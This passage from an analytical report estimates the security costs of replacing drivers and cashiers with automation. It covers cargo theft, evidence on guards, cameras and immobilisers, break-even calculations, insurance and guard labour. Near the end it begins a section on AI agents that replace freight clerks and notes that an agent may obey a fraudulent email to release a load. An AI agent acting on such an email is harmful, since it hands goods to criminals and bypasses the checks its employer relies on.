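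An estimator should forecast protests, pranks and theft separately. Protests depend on local politics and may affect many vehicles at once. Pranks probably depend on novelty and an audience, so they may become rarer as people get used to the machines. Theft depends on the resale value of the goods, and experienced thieves may wait until driverless trucks carry enough valuable freight to justify the effort of studying them. A city with many pranks and no organised theft in the first year could easily have few pranks and a lot of organised theft five years later.

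Remedies also depend on the offender's motive. A protester may welcome cameras because the protest is meant to be filmed. A prankster might stop if a voice from the robot speaks to him. Neither measure would do much against a gang that has already invested in jammers and a spare tractor, but a quick police response might.

The motive isn't always clear from the damage. Somebody who breaks a robotaxi's window could be making a political statement, acting on a dare or trying to get at a passenger's bag. The incident log should record what the offender did and took, and list the motive as unknown unless there is evidence for it. The PlusAI case belongs under attempted cargo theft because the thieves brought tractors and opened the doors, but with no arrests, nobody can say whether they belonged to an established gang.

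### Crimes that experts expect

Because few incidents have been recorded, researchers have also asked experts what might happen. Brown, Johnson and Tuptuk (2025), in *A scoping study*, first searched for crimes involving connected and autonomous vehicles, meaning vehicles that exchange data with other systems or drive themselves. They found 70 news articles about incidents and 12 academic articles on crime. They added 35 surveys of possible attacks on the vehicles' security and 29 papers on attacks that the surveys had missed. From these sources, they identified 22 crime threats.

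Experts at a two-day workshop then invented six more threats and rated all 28 for how much harm each would do, how easily criminals could carry it out, how often it would happen and how hard it would be to defeat. Illegal transportation, vehicle theft, theft of vehicle parts, ransom and vandalism were among the highest-rated threats.

The study is useful for listing possible crimes, including some that a haulier might overlook. A company worried about its cargo may not have considered that somebody could steal the truck's expensive sensors, or immobilise the fleet and demand money. As McGinley warned, an attack on the software could also affect many trucks on the same day, whereas an ordinary thief has to rob them one at a time.

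However, the ratings reflect experts' predictions of how often each crime would happen, not measured crime rates, and a rare crime can rate highly if its harm is severe. News outlets also favour unusual incidents over ordinary ones, so 70 articles can't show how common any type of incident is. A forecaster who wants to use the ranking could record a probability for each of the 28 threats now and compare it with the incidents of the next few years.

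In December 2025, Europol's Innovation Lab published a foresight report on drones, robots and other unmanned systems. Van der Hoeven's *Europol Warns* describes its contents as plausible scenarios rather than predictions. The report deals largely with criminals who use such machines, while a haulier mostly needs to know about criminals who attack them. Its scenarios can suggest precautions to consider, but they provide no theft rate for driverless trucks.

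According to Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, Europol considers 2022 the year when organised crime began to use unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and under water. Because this claim concerns the past, police forces could test it by counting the unmanned systems they seized each year, as long as they also recorded how much effort they put into finding them.

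## Choosing what replaces the human guardian

A driver or cashier does several protective jobs, but most replacements do only one or two. A lock, for example, delays a thief but doesn't alert anyone. A company that removes a worker will therefore often need more than one replacement. It can put people back on the site, pay people to watch from elsewhere, install automated monitoring, make the goods harder to take, or make them useless to a thief.

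The table matches these options to the eight functions in the inventory.

| Lost function | Possible replacements | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Being seen | Guards; visible cameras with somebody watching | One randomised trial of guards; many studies of cameras |
| Noticing | Remote staff; sensors; AI video analysis | Fair for monitored cameras; little independent evidence for AI |
| Checking | Terminal staff; confirmation through a second channel | Good for ticket gates; weak for freight |
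| Controlling access | Gates, locks, engine immobilisers | Strong for immobilisers in cars |
| Refusing | A rule that holds a release or a new destination until a second person approves it | Almost none |
| Calling for help | An alarm with a direct line to somebody who will come | One randomised trial with police cars |
| Moving the target away | Fewer stops; devices that prevent a thief from moving it | Strong for cars; untested for driverless trucks |
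| Giving evidence | Recordings, trackers and logs | Useful to investigators; little sign that they deter |

### Guards at railway stations

Putting people back is the oldest option, but researchers have rarely tested it well. One systematic review found only three before-and-after studies of security guards, mainly in car parks. *'Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence'* (Ariel, Bland and Sutherland, 2017) later reported a randomised trial at railway stations in south-west England. For six months, guards made extra patrols at 21 stations chosen at random, while 20 others carried on as usual. The guards wore uniforms but had no weapons and no power of arrest. They concentrated on the places in each station with the most recorded crime, such as platforms and bicycle sheds.

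Ariel and colleagues summarise the result as a significant 16% fall in crimes reported by victims, but their detailed results are weaker. After adjustment for the previous year's crime, the stations with extra patrols averaged 36.33 crimes and the others 40.09, a 9% difference that could plausibly be due to chance. They seem to have calculated the 16% by dividing a difference for one part of the stations by the average for whole stations. Crime hardly changed at the spots the guards patrolled but was about a fifth lower elsewhere in the same stations, perhaps because people saw the guards walking between spots. But the stations with extra patrols started with nearly twice as much crime as the others, and with only 41 stations, a few large ones could have produced much of the result.

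The guards also spent very little time at these spots. Their trackers recorded 11,261 minutes at the 21 stations over the six months, or about three minutes per station per day, compared with just under two at the other stations. Because both groups had so little guarding, the trial can't show what happens when a worker who was there for ten hours a day leaves.

In the trial, guards recorded 1.33 thefts per 10 million passengers at the stations with extra patrols and 0.36 at the others, presumably because guards who are there more often see more. A company that judged its guards by their own log could therefore mistake better detection for more theft.

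Guards are expensive when they protect only one thing. The guards in this trial earned about £8.50 an hour, so one post staffed day and night would have cost around £74,000 a year in wages alone. That may be reasonable for a terminal with a hundred trailers, but nobody would pay it to guard each truck. The Dutch tram patrols also cost more than they recovered in fares.

### Cameras, with and without somebody watching

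Researchers have tested cameras much more often. In 2019, the American criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues combined 76 evaluations, most of them British or American. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a summary for British police, gives the main result as 13% less crime in places with cameras than in places without. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) gives it as 10%. Both figures come from a ratio of 1.14, meaning that crime in the comparison areas ended up 14% higher than in the camera areas, relative to where each started. That is about 12% less crime in the camera areas (1 ÷ 1.14 = 0.88). The small differences come from rounding and from the formula that Gaffney and colleagues chose.

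Crime was 15% lower in the 54 schemes where somebody watched the footage live. In schemes that only recorded, it was about 2% lower, and the true effect could be anywhere from 7% less crime to 5% more.

This is the best available evidence that cameras need someone watching them, but it compares different schemes in different places. Thirty of the 54 monitored schemes were British, no British study tested cameras that only recorded, and British schemes did better than average. Many of them also came with better lighting, fences or guards. Across the whole review, cameras combined with several other measures reduced crime by 34%, while cameras on their own reduced it by about 8%, just short of statistical significance. The 15% reduction may therefore be partly due to those other measures.

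Car parks had the largest reduction, at 37%, and were the places in the review most like a truck yard. However, Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014) point out in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* that the car parks in earlier reviews had all received other improvements along with the cameras, so a haulier who buys only cameras can't count on the same reduction.

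A more basic problem with all of these percentages is that the review measured the effect of adding cameras, whereas a company that automates also removes a worker. A camera that cuts crime by 15% could still leave the site with more crime than it had when the worker was there.

Cameras may also take years to have an effect, and then lose it. Piza, Welsh and colleagues followed a camera system in Newark, New Jersey, for 11 years in *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?* (2025). Car theft fell significantly only in the third and fourth years, and the effect later faded, so a one-year trial would have missed both the main benefit and its loss. Weaker evidence suggested that robbery moved elsewhere in the first two years and that theft from cars did so in the last three.

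### Why detection needs a response

Newark had two operators to watch 146 cameras. They reported about 27 incidents a week in the system's first 19 weeks, but only about two a week once all the cameras were running. They had too many screens to watch, and they had also lost faith in the police response. One operator said she hadn't reported an incident "because by the time the radio car gets there they'll be long gone".

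In the 2014 trial, Piza and colleagues tried to fix both problems. They randomly divided 38 groups of cameras into two sets and gave one set an extra operator, who could radio two police cars assigned only to those calls. Violent crime and disorder fell significantly compared with the areas that had only the ordinary cameras, though drug dealing changed much less. Both sets had cameras, so the improvement came from the extra attention and the faster response. The trial can't separate the effects of those two changes, and few hauliers can have two police cars on standby.

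English control rooms had a similar problem. According to Gaffney and colleagues, an evaluation of 13 camera schemes found that operators often had no direct line to the police. When those operators saw a crime, they rang 999, where their calls got no priority.

Whether a guard arrives in time depends on when the alarm goes off. Suppose thieves need 15 minutes to cut the lock on a trailer and another eight to unload it, and a guard arrives 20 minutes after an alarm. If the sensor is on the trailer door, the alarm goes off after the thieves have cut the lock, and they finish 12 minutes before the guard arrives. If the sensor is on the fence, the alarm goes off 23 minutes before they finish, and the guard arrives with three minutes to spare. The time spent cutting the lock helps the guard only if the alarm goes off before the thieves start cutting.

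Those 20 minutes have to include the time a person takes to look at the picture, decide that it shows a theft, and reach someone who can go. If the remote operator is busy with another site for five minutes, the guard is too late again. Thieves who bring their own tractor may be gone with the whole trailer before a guard can arrive, and the alarm is then useful mainly for starting a pursuit.

Slow responses also weaken deterrence over time. Piza and colleagues cite interviews in which most prisoners did not see cameras as a serious threat and worried more about whether the police would come. Prisoners who had been caught or convicted with the help of camera footage took cameras more seriously. Offenders seem to learn from experience whether anyone is likely to respond, so cameras that nobody responds to may protect a yard only until the first successful theft.

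### Remote guards, robots and AI video analysis

Companies are now automating security work too. In remote guarding, a person in a control room watches many sites and speaks to intruders through a loudspeaker. The guard can give a warning within seconds, much sooner than a patrol car could arrive, but its effect depends on the intruder believing that somebody will come.

The figures on remote guarding come mostly from the companies that sell it. ASIS International's *When Retail Risk Strikes* describes a 2026 report by one of them, Interface Systems, which handled 1.6 million monitoring requests and 53,369 high-priority incidents (about three per shop) at more than 18,000 American shops in 2025. The report doesn't compare these shops with shops that lacked the service, so its figures show the control room's workload but not how many thefts it prevented. About 1.1 million of the requests seem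 to have come from shop staff asking for help, so the service mostly supported people who were still in the building. It may work less well in shops without staff.

There is even less evidence that patrol robots prevent crime. New York police tried one in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and withdrew it after a few months. Officers accompanied it, so it would have been hard to tell whether the robot caused any fall in crime. No operator appears to have published a controlled test of whether patrol robots reduce theft.

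In the nearest experiment, *Reducing deviant consumer behaviour with service robot guardians*, Dootson, Greer and colleagues (2022) asked 553 Americans to imagine being served by a self-service machine, one of several robots or a human employee, and to rate how likely they were to misbehave. Human-like robots discouraged misbehaviour more than self-service machines did, but less than human employees. The ranking is plausible, but participants were predicting their own behaviour in an imaginary shop. The experiment measured no thefts, so it can't provide a percentage for a forecast.

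AI video analysis addresses the problem Newark's operators had, since software can watch every camera all night, but false alarms make it difficult to use well. Suppose a camera in a yard sees 500 movements a night from staff, trucks and foxes, and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. That makes five false alarms a night, or 1,825 a year. If the yard has two thefts a year, the remote guard will see more than 900 false alarms for each real one and will probably start to dismiss alarms quickly. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the number of false alarms per night at a similar site, as well as the share of intruders detected.

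Some systems act before any person has looked. *Effectiveness of surveillance technology for the prevention of suicides in public spaces*, a systematic review, describes sensors that can sound a warning on site and alert a control room. The same design could warn a thief at a trailer door. But the people in those studies were in distress and the staff wanted to help them, so any success is weak evidence of how a thief would react.

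### Engine immobilisers

Engine immobilisers in cars are the best case for replacing human protection with a machine. An immobiliser electronically cuts the ignition or fuel circuit unless it receives the right code, usually from a chip in the key. It works without detecting a thief or alerting anyone, so it doesn't depend on how quickly someone responds.

American carmakers began fitting immobilisers largely because of a 1984 law. It required them to stamp identifying numbers on the parts of frequently stolen models, but exempted models with an equally effective anti-theft device. From 1986, General Motors fitted immobilisers to its most stolen cars, including the Pontiac Firebird and the Chevrolet Camaro, which had the highest theft rates of any new cars in the country in 1985.

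*The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) compared the General Motors models with similar cars that had no immobiliser. Between 1983 and 1988, thieves stole an average of 9.53 of every 1,000 new cars of these models each year, and 4.46 of every 1,000 comparison cars. Between 1992 and 1995, the rate for the General Motors models was 2.09, a fall of 78%, while the rate for the comparison cars had barely changed, at 4.30.

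Theft rates for the protected models fell to half the rate for similar cars. These models were chosen for their very high theft rates, so they might have become less popular with thieves anyway. That could explain a fall towards the rate for similar cars, but not one so far below it. British government researchers found falls of a similar size in popular models in Britain.

Farrell goes further and credits the immobiliser with the whole 80% fall in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020. The timing fits, since theft of new cars fell about three years before theft of all cars, as expected if protection arrived with new models. But other researchers' estimates are lower. A Dutch study attributed at least 60% of the fall in the Netherlands to immobilisers, or 40% after allowing for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. Farrell reasonably replies that the study missed devices fitted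 before 1995 and measured switching when unprotected cars were still plentiful. However, many other crimes fell in America over the same decades, and whatever reduced those may have reduced car theft as well. Farrell suggests that the immobiliser may have reduced them too, by keeping teenagers from starting with an easy crime, but he doesn't test this. The 78% figure is therefore much better supported than the claim about the whole country.

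Stamping numbers on parts, which was meant to make stolen cars harder to sell, reduced theft far less. Marked cars had up to 20% fewer thefts than expected when new, but the benefit seemed to disappear by the time they were two years old. Professional thieves had apparently learned to remove the numbers, and many police officers and repair shops didn't know about them. Making goods useless to a thief works only if the thief can't undo the measure, or if buyers check for it.

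Hyundai and Kia went on selling many cars in the United States with ordinary keys and no immobiliser long after most other makers had started fitting them. In the early 2020s, social media videos showed how to start these cars with a USB cable, and thefts rose sharply. The companies responded with a software update. The cars had been vulnerable for years before the videos appeared, so a low theft rate in those years did not prove that they were secure. Canada has required immobilisers in new cars since 2007, and comparing theft rates for the same models in the two countries would help to isolate the immobiliser's effect.

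A haulier can't assume the 78% applies to trucks. Immobilisers have generally reduced joyriding and other temporary theft more than theft for resale, and cargo thieves want to sell what they take. An immobiliser in the tractor also doesn't protect a trailer that thieves can attach to their own tractor. The trailer needs its own equivalent, such as a lock on the coupling or brakes that release only on an authorised signal. The Nevada and California thefts suggest that this would protect against a common method, but nobody seems to have measured how much protection it would give.

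### Displacement and adaptation

Displacement can cancel out most of a measure's benefit. Steering locks became compulsory on new British cars in 1970, and by 1973 the share of stolen cars that were new had fallen from 20.9% to 5.1%. But thieves took older cars instead, and the overall theft rate stayed about the same, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49*. Figures for new cars alone would have made the locks look much more effective than they were.

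*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. Researchers had checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of the checks. In 27%, they found that crime also fell beyond the protected targets, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented.

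*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, seems to contradict this. It reports that 38 of 69 studies (55%) found some displacement. But CREST counted studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted each check for displacement within a study. If a study checks in ten ways and finds displacement once, it adds one positive result out of ten to their figure but counts as a positive study in CREST's.

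Neither review covers cargo gangs well. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, nearly half of the 572 checks looked for crime moving to another place, and only 49 looked for a change of tactics. But a gang that can no longer steal parked trailers is likely to try fraud, which could happen anywhere. The Center also expects career criminals and people who steal for money to adapt more than opportunists.

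Von Lampe (2011) objects more broadly in *Application of the Framework of Situational Crime Prevention to 'Organized Crime'* that organised offenders have more resources, so they depend less on any particular opportunity, and that the presence of other people doesn't always discourage them. For example, CREST reports that after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, cocaine traffickers used port employees who could get them past the checks.

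Cargo thieves seem to adapt as well. In *The displacement effect in cargo theft*, Ekwall (2009) considers displacement a likely reason why theft persists despite precautions. According to a summary by the Cross-border Research Association, warehouse security had improved faster than road security, and thieves increasingly targeted goods in transit. Ekwall warns that cause and effect are hard to establish, and expects displacement to be partial. That seems right, because new methods, such as planting a driver, take time and money.

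Partial displacement can still increase losses, and a count of incidents would not show it. If a new lock prevents 100 thefts worth $30,000 each, and the gang commits 20 frauds worth $200,000 each instead, the number of crimes falls by 80% while losses rise from $3 million to $4 million.

To see whether a new lock has led thieves to change their methods, companies can record how each theft and attempt happened. *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* (Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes new methods that arise because prevention blocked the old ones from those that offenders adopt because they work better. The framework is theoretical, but it suggests comparing companies that fitted the lock with those that didn't. If a new fraud appears only at companies with the lock, the lock may have caused it, but if it appears everywhere at once, thieves had probably found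 a better method anyway.

### Costs to customers and workers

A company can also harm other people while protecting its goods. In 2023, America's Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after false matches had led staff to follow and accuse innocent customers. Such mistakes become more likely as a system checks more people. If a shop scans 2,000 visitors a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will flag about 14 innocent people a week. A cashier can misjudge a customer too, but can usually ask a question before calling security.

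Surveillance doesn't reassure everyone equally. *The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities*, a study of Chinese cities, found that long-standing residents were less afraid of crime in cities with more cameras, while cameras made little difference to migrants. The study compares cities rather than running an experiment, and it measures fear of crime rather than crime itself. Still, a company that surveys only its regular customers may overestimate how much safer its cameras make people feel.

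Cameras that replace a human guardian can help or harm the remaining workers. At the jewellery shops in Interface's figures, nearly all requests were for remote escorts, in which a guard watches over an employee by camera. A manager could use the same cameras to time every break. Workers who expect that are likely to avoid or resent the cameras, and the company will then hear less from the people who know the site best. The company can reduce this problem by agreeing with staff, before installation, who may watch the recordings, for what purpose, and when to delete them.

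## Calculating the security cost of removing people

A company that has priced its locks, cameras and remote staff can compare them with the wages it expects to save:

Net saving = wages saved − change in expected loss − cost of replacement protection − allowance for rare large losses

Wages saved are the pay and benefits of the workers who leave, minus the pay of anyone who takes over their other duties. A driver also refuels the truck and deals with breakdowns, and somebody will still have to do both.

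Expected loss is the number of trips multiplied by the probability of theft on each trip and the value lost after recovery. Suppose a haulier makes 10,000 trips a year and loses one load in every 10,000. If a stolen load is worth $200,000 and the police recover a quarter of that on average, the expected loss is $150,000 a year. The formula uses the change in expected loss, so the haulier has to estimate the loss both with and without drivers. If drivers were responsible for many of the thefts, the change may be negative, which increases the saving.

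Replacement protection includes the people who answer the alarms as well as the equipment. The allowance covers losses too rare and large for an average to reflect properly. The calculation excludes the price of the driverless truck and any savings on fuel or crashes, which belong in the company's wider accounts.

### The break-even for a driverless load

Suppose removing the driver saves $500 a trip. Drivers cost the American trucking industry an average of $1.028 a mile in wages and benefits in 2025, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026), so $500 pays for about 486 miles. The average theft that year was worth $273,990, so one extra theft in every 548 trips would cancel the saving.

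To reach that level, theft would have to become about 190 times as common as CargoNet's figures for 2025 imply, which is about one theft per 104,000 loads if each truck carries 100 loads a year. Short and Murray's survey found more thefts but a much lower average loss, and on its figures theft would still have to become nearly 150 times as common. For ordinary freight, a tenfold rise in theft would add only about $24 a load on CargoNet's figures, or $30 on the survey's.

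The six pallets of Nvidia hardware that disappeared after leaving Oakland were reportedly worth $11.4 million. At that value, one extra theft in 22,800 trips would cancel the saving. Nobody knows how often thieves take such loads now, so the percentage increase needed to reach that point is uncertain. If they take one in 104,000, theft would have to become five or six times as common, but if they take one in 8,600, a 38% increase would be enough.

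The answer depends mainly on what is in the trailer, so a haulier should use the value of its own freight. The national average also changes quickly. Verisk put it at $202,364 for 2024, which would make the break-even one in 405, while the average for the first nine months of 2026 makes it one in 897. These averages include stolen goods that were later recovered. If owners got back a fifth of the value, the 2025 break-even would be one in 438.

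### Screening loads by value

A haulier can also calculate the most valuable load it should send without a driver. If removing the driver saves $500 per trip and causes one extra theft per 5,000 trips, the limit is $500 × 5,000, or $2.5 million.

The table shows what such a limit could do for a haulier with 1,000 loads. It assumes that 990 loads are worth $100,000 each and that removing the driver adds one theft per 10,000 trips. Thieves look for the other ten, which are worth $11.4 million each, so removing the driver adds one theft per 1,000 trips.

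| | All loads driverless | Ten valuable loads keep drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | $500,000 | $495,000 |
| Extra loss on ordinary loads | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Extra loss on valuable loads | $114,000 | $0 |
| Saving before other costs | $376,100 | $485,100 |

The haulier pays $5,000 in wages and avoids $114,000 in expected losses. This works only if the haulier knows what the loads are worth. The calculation also assumes that the driver is honest and would make theft less likely, which is far from certain after the Oakland theft. If only valuable loads have drivers, thieves can tell which trucks to follow. The haulier could put drivers on some ordinary loads as well, but each would cost another $500.

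### A supermarket that replaces cashiers

The same method works for shops. Average sales per supermarket were $668,377 a week in 2025, or about $34.8 million a year, according to *Food Industry Facts* from FMI, the American food retailers' association. The mean wage of a cashier in a food shop was $16.44 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Food and Beverage Stores*.

Suppose such a supermarket installs its first self-checkout machines and replaces 320 cashier hours a week (eight full-time jobs) with 112 supervisor hours at the same wage. Shrink then rises by 22%, the average first-year increase in Hopkins's study. The table uses the two levels of normal shrink that ECR Retail Loss has assumed for grocers.

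| | Shrink of 0.67% before | Shrink of 1.5% before |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers' wages saved | $274,000 | $274,000 |
| Extra shrink | $51,000 | $115,000 |
| Supervisor's wages | $96,000 | $96,000 |
| Saving before the cost of the machines | $127,000 | $63,000 |

The higher shrink cancels more than three-quarters of the wage saving. If the supermarket could remove only 200 cashier hours, it would lose about $39,000 a year before paying for any machines. The extra $115,000 of shrink equals about 16% of the roughly $730,000 a year the supermarket earns at FMI's average net profit of 2.1%.

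These estimates can be checked against ECR Retail Loss's older rule that each 1% of sales going through self-checkout adds one basis point of shrink. If a quarter of this supermarket's sales went through self-checkout, as in an example reported by Fuels Market News, it would lose an extra $87,000, which is between the two figures in the table.

Several of the assumptions understate the net savings from the machines. The wages leave out benefits, and some of the 22% may come from a general rise in shoplifting. Better supervision may also recover part of the loss. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics*, from a company that sells loss-prevention technology, reports that extra training for supervisors reduced shrink by 0.23% of sales. That would save $80,000 a year here, but the shop should test the training before budgeting for the saving.

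### Ranges instead of single numbers

Little is known about the theft rate, so it is better to calculate the net saving with a favourable, a middle and an unfavourable value for each input than to give a single figure. This invented example does so for one driverless trip.

| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | $500 | $400 | $250 |
| Change in thefts | 1 fewer per 50,000 trips | 1 more per 20,000 | 1 more per 2,000 |
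| Value lost per theft | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Change in expected loss | −$2 | $10 | $200 |
| Replacement protection | $20 | $50 | $100 |
| Saving before the allowance | $482 | $340 | −$50 |

The next step is to change one input at a time. If only the theft rate in the middle column is changed to its unfavourable value, the saving falls from $340 to $250. If only the wage figure is changed, it falls to $190. This haulier would learn more from checking how much driver time it will save than from spending another month on the theft data.

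The four inputs are unlikely to all be unfavourable at once, so the last column exaggerates the danger. A spreadsheet can pick values for them at random thousands of times and count how often the haulier loses money. But the inputs shouldn't vary independently, because valuable loads attract more thieves. A simulation that ignores this link will produce too few bad results.

### Letting the theft rate rise

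Thieves may need time to study the new trucks, so an estimator can let the theft rate grow over time. The next table assumes one extra theft per 20,000 trips in the first year, a rate that triples every year, a loss of $273,990 per theft and a wage saving of $500.

| Year | Extra thefts | Cost per trip | Saving per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 | $14 | $486 |
| 2 | 1 in 6,667 | $41 | $459 |
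| 3 | 1 in 2,222 | $123 | $377 |
| 4 | 1 in 741 | $370 | $130 |
| 5 | 1 in 247 | $1,110 | −$610 |

The haulier is losing heavily by the end of the five years, although the average saving over the period, $168, looks acceptable. A pilot of 1,000 trips in the first year would probably have had no extra thefts.

Nobody has measured how fast thieves learn about driverless trucks, and tripling is a pessimistic guess. If the rate doubled each year instead, the saving in the fifth year would still be $281. But cargo thieves adapt within a year or two. Verisk reported that in 2025 incidents fell 11% in Los Angeles County and rose 82% in neighbouring Kern County. It also expected gangs to misdirect more loads from honest carriers in 2026.

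The haulier can adapt too. It could decide in advance to fit better locks, or put drivers back on some routes, if extra thefts exceed one in 2,000 trips. The forecast should then include the cost of these measures and the losses that occur before the haulier notices the increase.

### Rare large losses

EPIC Brokers' *The Last Human Driver* (2026) points out that insurers model catastrophes such as hurricanes by location, but a bad update or a ransomware attack could affect trucks in several states at once. EPIC sells insurance advice and gains from worried clients, but any fleet with a central dispatch system faces this risk.

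Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a year and loses two loads on average in unrelated thefts. There is also a 1% chance each year that an intruder in the dispatch system diverts 50 loads. That risk raises the average loss only from 2 to 2.5 loads a year, but it raises the chance of losing ten or more from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 100.

At $273,990 a load, the 50 loads are worth $13.7 million. The expected cost is only $137,000 a year, or $14 a trip, but losing all 50 loads in one year would bankrupt the company. To survive that, it could keep $13.7 million in reserve. If tying up that money costs 5% a year, the reserve adds about $68 a trip, bringing the allowance to roughly $82. A company that insures against the event should use the premium as its allowance instead. Either way, the event should be left out of the expected loss, because the allowance already covers it.

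Past experience is little help in estimating the 1% annual risk, because a fleet that faces it has a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident. Limiting the damage may be easier than estimating the probability. If the system requires a person to approve any changes after the first five in a day, the worst-case loss falls from $13.7 million to about $1.4 million.

### Costs that fall on other people

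An insured haulier doesn't bear the whole cost of a theft. If its policy has a $25,000 deductible, one extra theft in 50 trips would cancel a saving of $500 per trip. For the haulier and insurer together, the break-even rate is still one in 548. If the rate of extra thefts falls between these two, removing drivers makes money for the haulier but loses money overall.

Wells (2026), in *Finding the Best Defense to Protect Against Cargo Theft*, reports that some insurers have raised rates and deductibles and excluded more thefts from cover. If insurers raise rates for the whole industry, hauliers that kept their drivers will pay for thefts from those that didn't. Underwriters also often buy reinsurance for valuable shipments, and McGinley says they pass the cost on to customers.

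Neighbouring firms may lose protection they never paid for. A driver asleep in a lorry park may deter thieves from the next trailer as well as his own, and a company that moves its lorries to a fenced terminal leaves the remaining trailers more exposed. On the other hand, a driver who is no longer on the road at night can't be attacked there.

The public pays for police time, which is a small part of the total cost of a stolen truckload but can exceed a shop's loss from a theft. If two hours of police time cost $120, a $30 theft costs the public four times what it costs the retailer. *Cargo theft prevention* (2019), by IUMI, the international association of marine insurers, calls on public authorities to do more against cargo theft. IUMI's members would benefit from this, but so would most people who send freight.

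An estimator can calculate the net saving twice, once for the company and once for everyone affected. The second calculation should count each stolen load only once, rather than adding the insurer's payout to the owner's loss.

### Guard labour

Some of the wages saved on drivers and cashiers go to guards, control-room staff and fraud investigators instead. In *Guard Labor*, the economists Bowles and Jayadev (2004) use "guard labour" for people who provide security or impose discipline at work. In a later article quoted by Econlib (2007), they put it at roughly one in four workers in the American economy, a share that had grown fourfold since 1890. Sweden's share was less than half as large.

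They also found more guard labour in countries with more inequality, and argued that employers spend more on supervision because inequality erodes trust. In *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, Petach and Wilson (2024) studied local labour markets and found that guard labour's share rose from 19.5% in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017.

Critics object to what the measure includes. Supervisors are the largest group, and Econlib argues that they help other people produce more. If supervisors added nothing, a firm could make more money by getting rid of them. The measure also counts prisoners and some of the unemployed, who aren't guarding anything.

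Geloso and Kufenko (2017), in *Inequality and Guard Labor, or Prohibition and Guard Labor?*, dispute the cause, arguing that enforcing bans on drugs and other goods creates violence and distrust, which firms then pay to protect themselves against. In their results, enforcement predicts guard labour better than inequality does, and the link with inequality depends on whether they measure income before or after tax. They present this as an addition to Bowles and Jayadev's explanation, and both could be right.

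The measure also leaves out incidental guarding, which is a problem when it is applied to automation. If a haulier replaces 100 drivers with 20 remote guards, guard labour rises by 20 although fewer people are protecting the freight. A rise in guard labour after automation therefore doesn't show that protection has improved or that crime has got worse. An estimator can avoid the dispute over supervisors by counting only the hours of people the company pays to protect its goods, and entering their wages under replacement protection.

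### What cargo insurers charge

The price insurers charge to cover driverless freight against theft would be a useful check on all these estimates, but no insurer appears to have published one. Robotics and Automation News (2025) does report that the driverless truck operator Bot Auto obtained insurance, including cargo cover, through the broker Marsh.

The published insurance prices mostly concern crashes, repairs and injuries, so they don't measure the risk of cargo theft. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that the insurer Lemonade charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when the car is driving itself. But a Japanese insurer's policy for AI robots costs about 20% more than ordinary industrial cover.

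Insurers normally price a fleet from its past losses, and driverless fleets have almost none. In Munich Re's *AV growth revving up the trucking industry, but roadblocks still ahead*, the insurer's head of mobility says that underwriters use near misses and data from individual trips instead. A failed theft is the equivalent of a near miss, so a haulier that records failed attempts may be able to negotiate a better price. One insurance specialist quoted in Insurance Business' *Driverless trucks are here* was more doubtful, saying "I don't know how to underwrite the integrity of engineered software today".

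Underwriters' expectations have also become more cautious. McGinley forecast lower premiums in 2016, but in *Driverless trucking* (2021) said only that theft might fall "if all works as expected", and wanted underwriters to examine a haulier's cyber controls and backup plans. Falvey Insurance Group's *Autonomous Freight in 2026* (2026) adds that people cause many losses but can also keep them from getting worse. A passenger in a faulty robotaxi can call for help, but a driverless truck carrying only freight has nobody aboard to do so. Each theft could therefore cost more, even if driverless trucks have fewer thefts.

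A haulier can roughly estimate the security cost of removing drivers by asking for two insurance quotes on the same loads, one with drivers and one without. Both quotes must have the same deductible and limit on theft claims. AXA XL's *Driverless Trucks and Motor Truck Cargo Insurance* explains that goods attractive to thieves already carry higher prices, large deductibles or theft limits, so a cheaper quote may cover less. The difference between two matching quotes will still include the cost of crashes and a margin for the insurer's uncertainty, so the haulier should break it down by cause before treating it as the cost of extra theft.

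### Errors and their direction

Most mistakes in these calculations push the estimated saving in a predictable direction.

| Mistake | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Using an average theft rate for unusually valuable goods | Too high |
| Leaving out remote staff, supervisors or repairs | Too high |
| Assuming that theft stays at its first-year level while offenders are still learning | Too high |
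| Leaving out losses that affect many trucks at once | Too high |
| Counting only the deductible when estimating the cost to everyone | Too high |
| Assuming that the driver was always with the load | Too low |
| Leaving out thefts that drivers commit or assist | Too low |
| Ignoring goods that the police recover | Too low |
| Blaming the machines for a general rise in shoplifting | Too low |
| Valuing stolen stock at its selling price when the shop can replace it at cost | Too low |
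| Using a loss figure that already includes security spending | Too low |

The two groups of errors won't necessarily cancel out. Many of the errors that overstate the saving involve costs that arrive late or fall on somebody else. A manager who reviews the project after a year, using only the department's own accounts, will therefore probably conclude that the estimate was right.

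## Forecasting the security cost of AI agents

A freight clerk who finds an email odd may call the carrier before releasing a load. If an AI agent has taken over the job, its language model may notice the same oddity, or it may do what the email asks. Companies have used agents in such jobs for only a short time, so a forecast has to combine test results for the agents with data on losses from older kinds of automation.

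### Jobs that used to include a check

| Job | What a clerk might have questioned | What a criminal gains if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Booking freight | A carrier that has just changed hands | A whole truckload |
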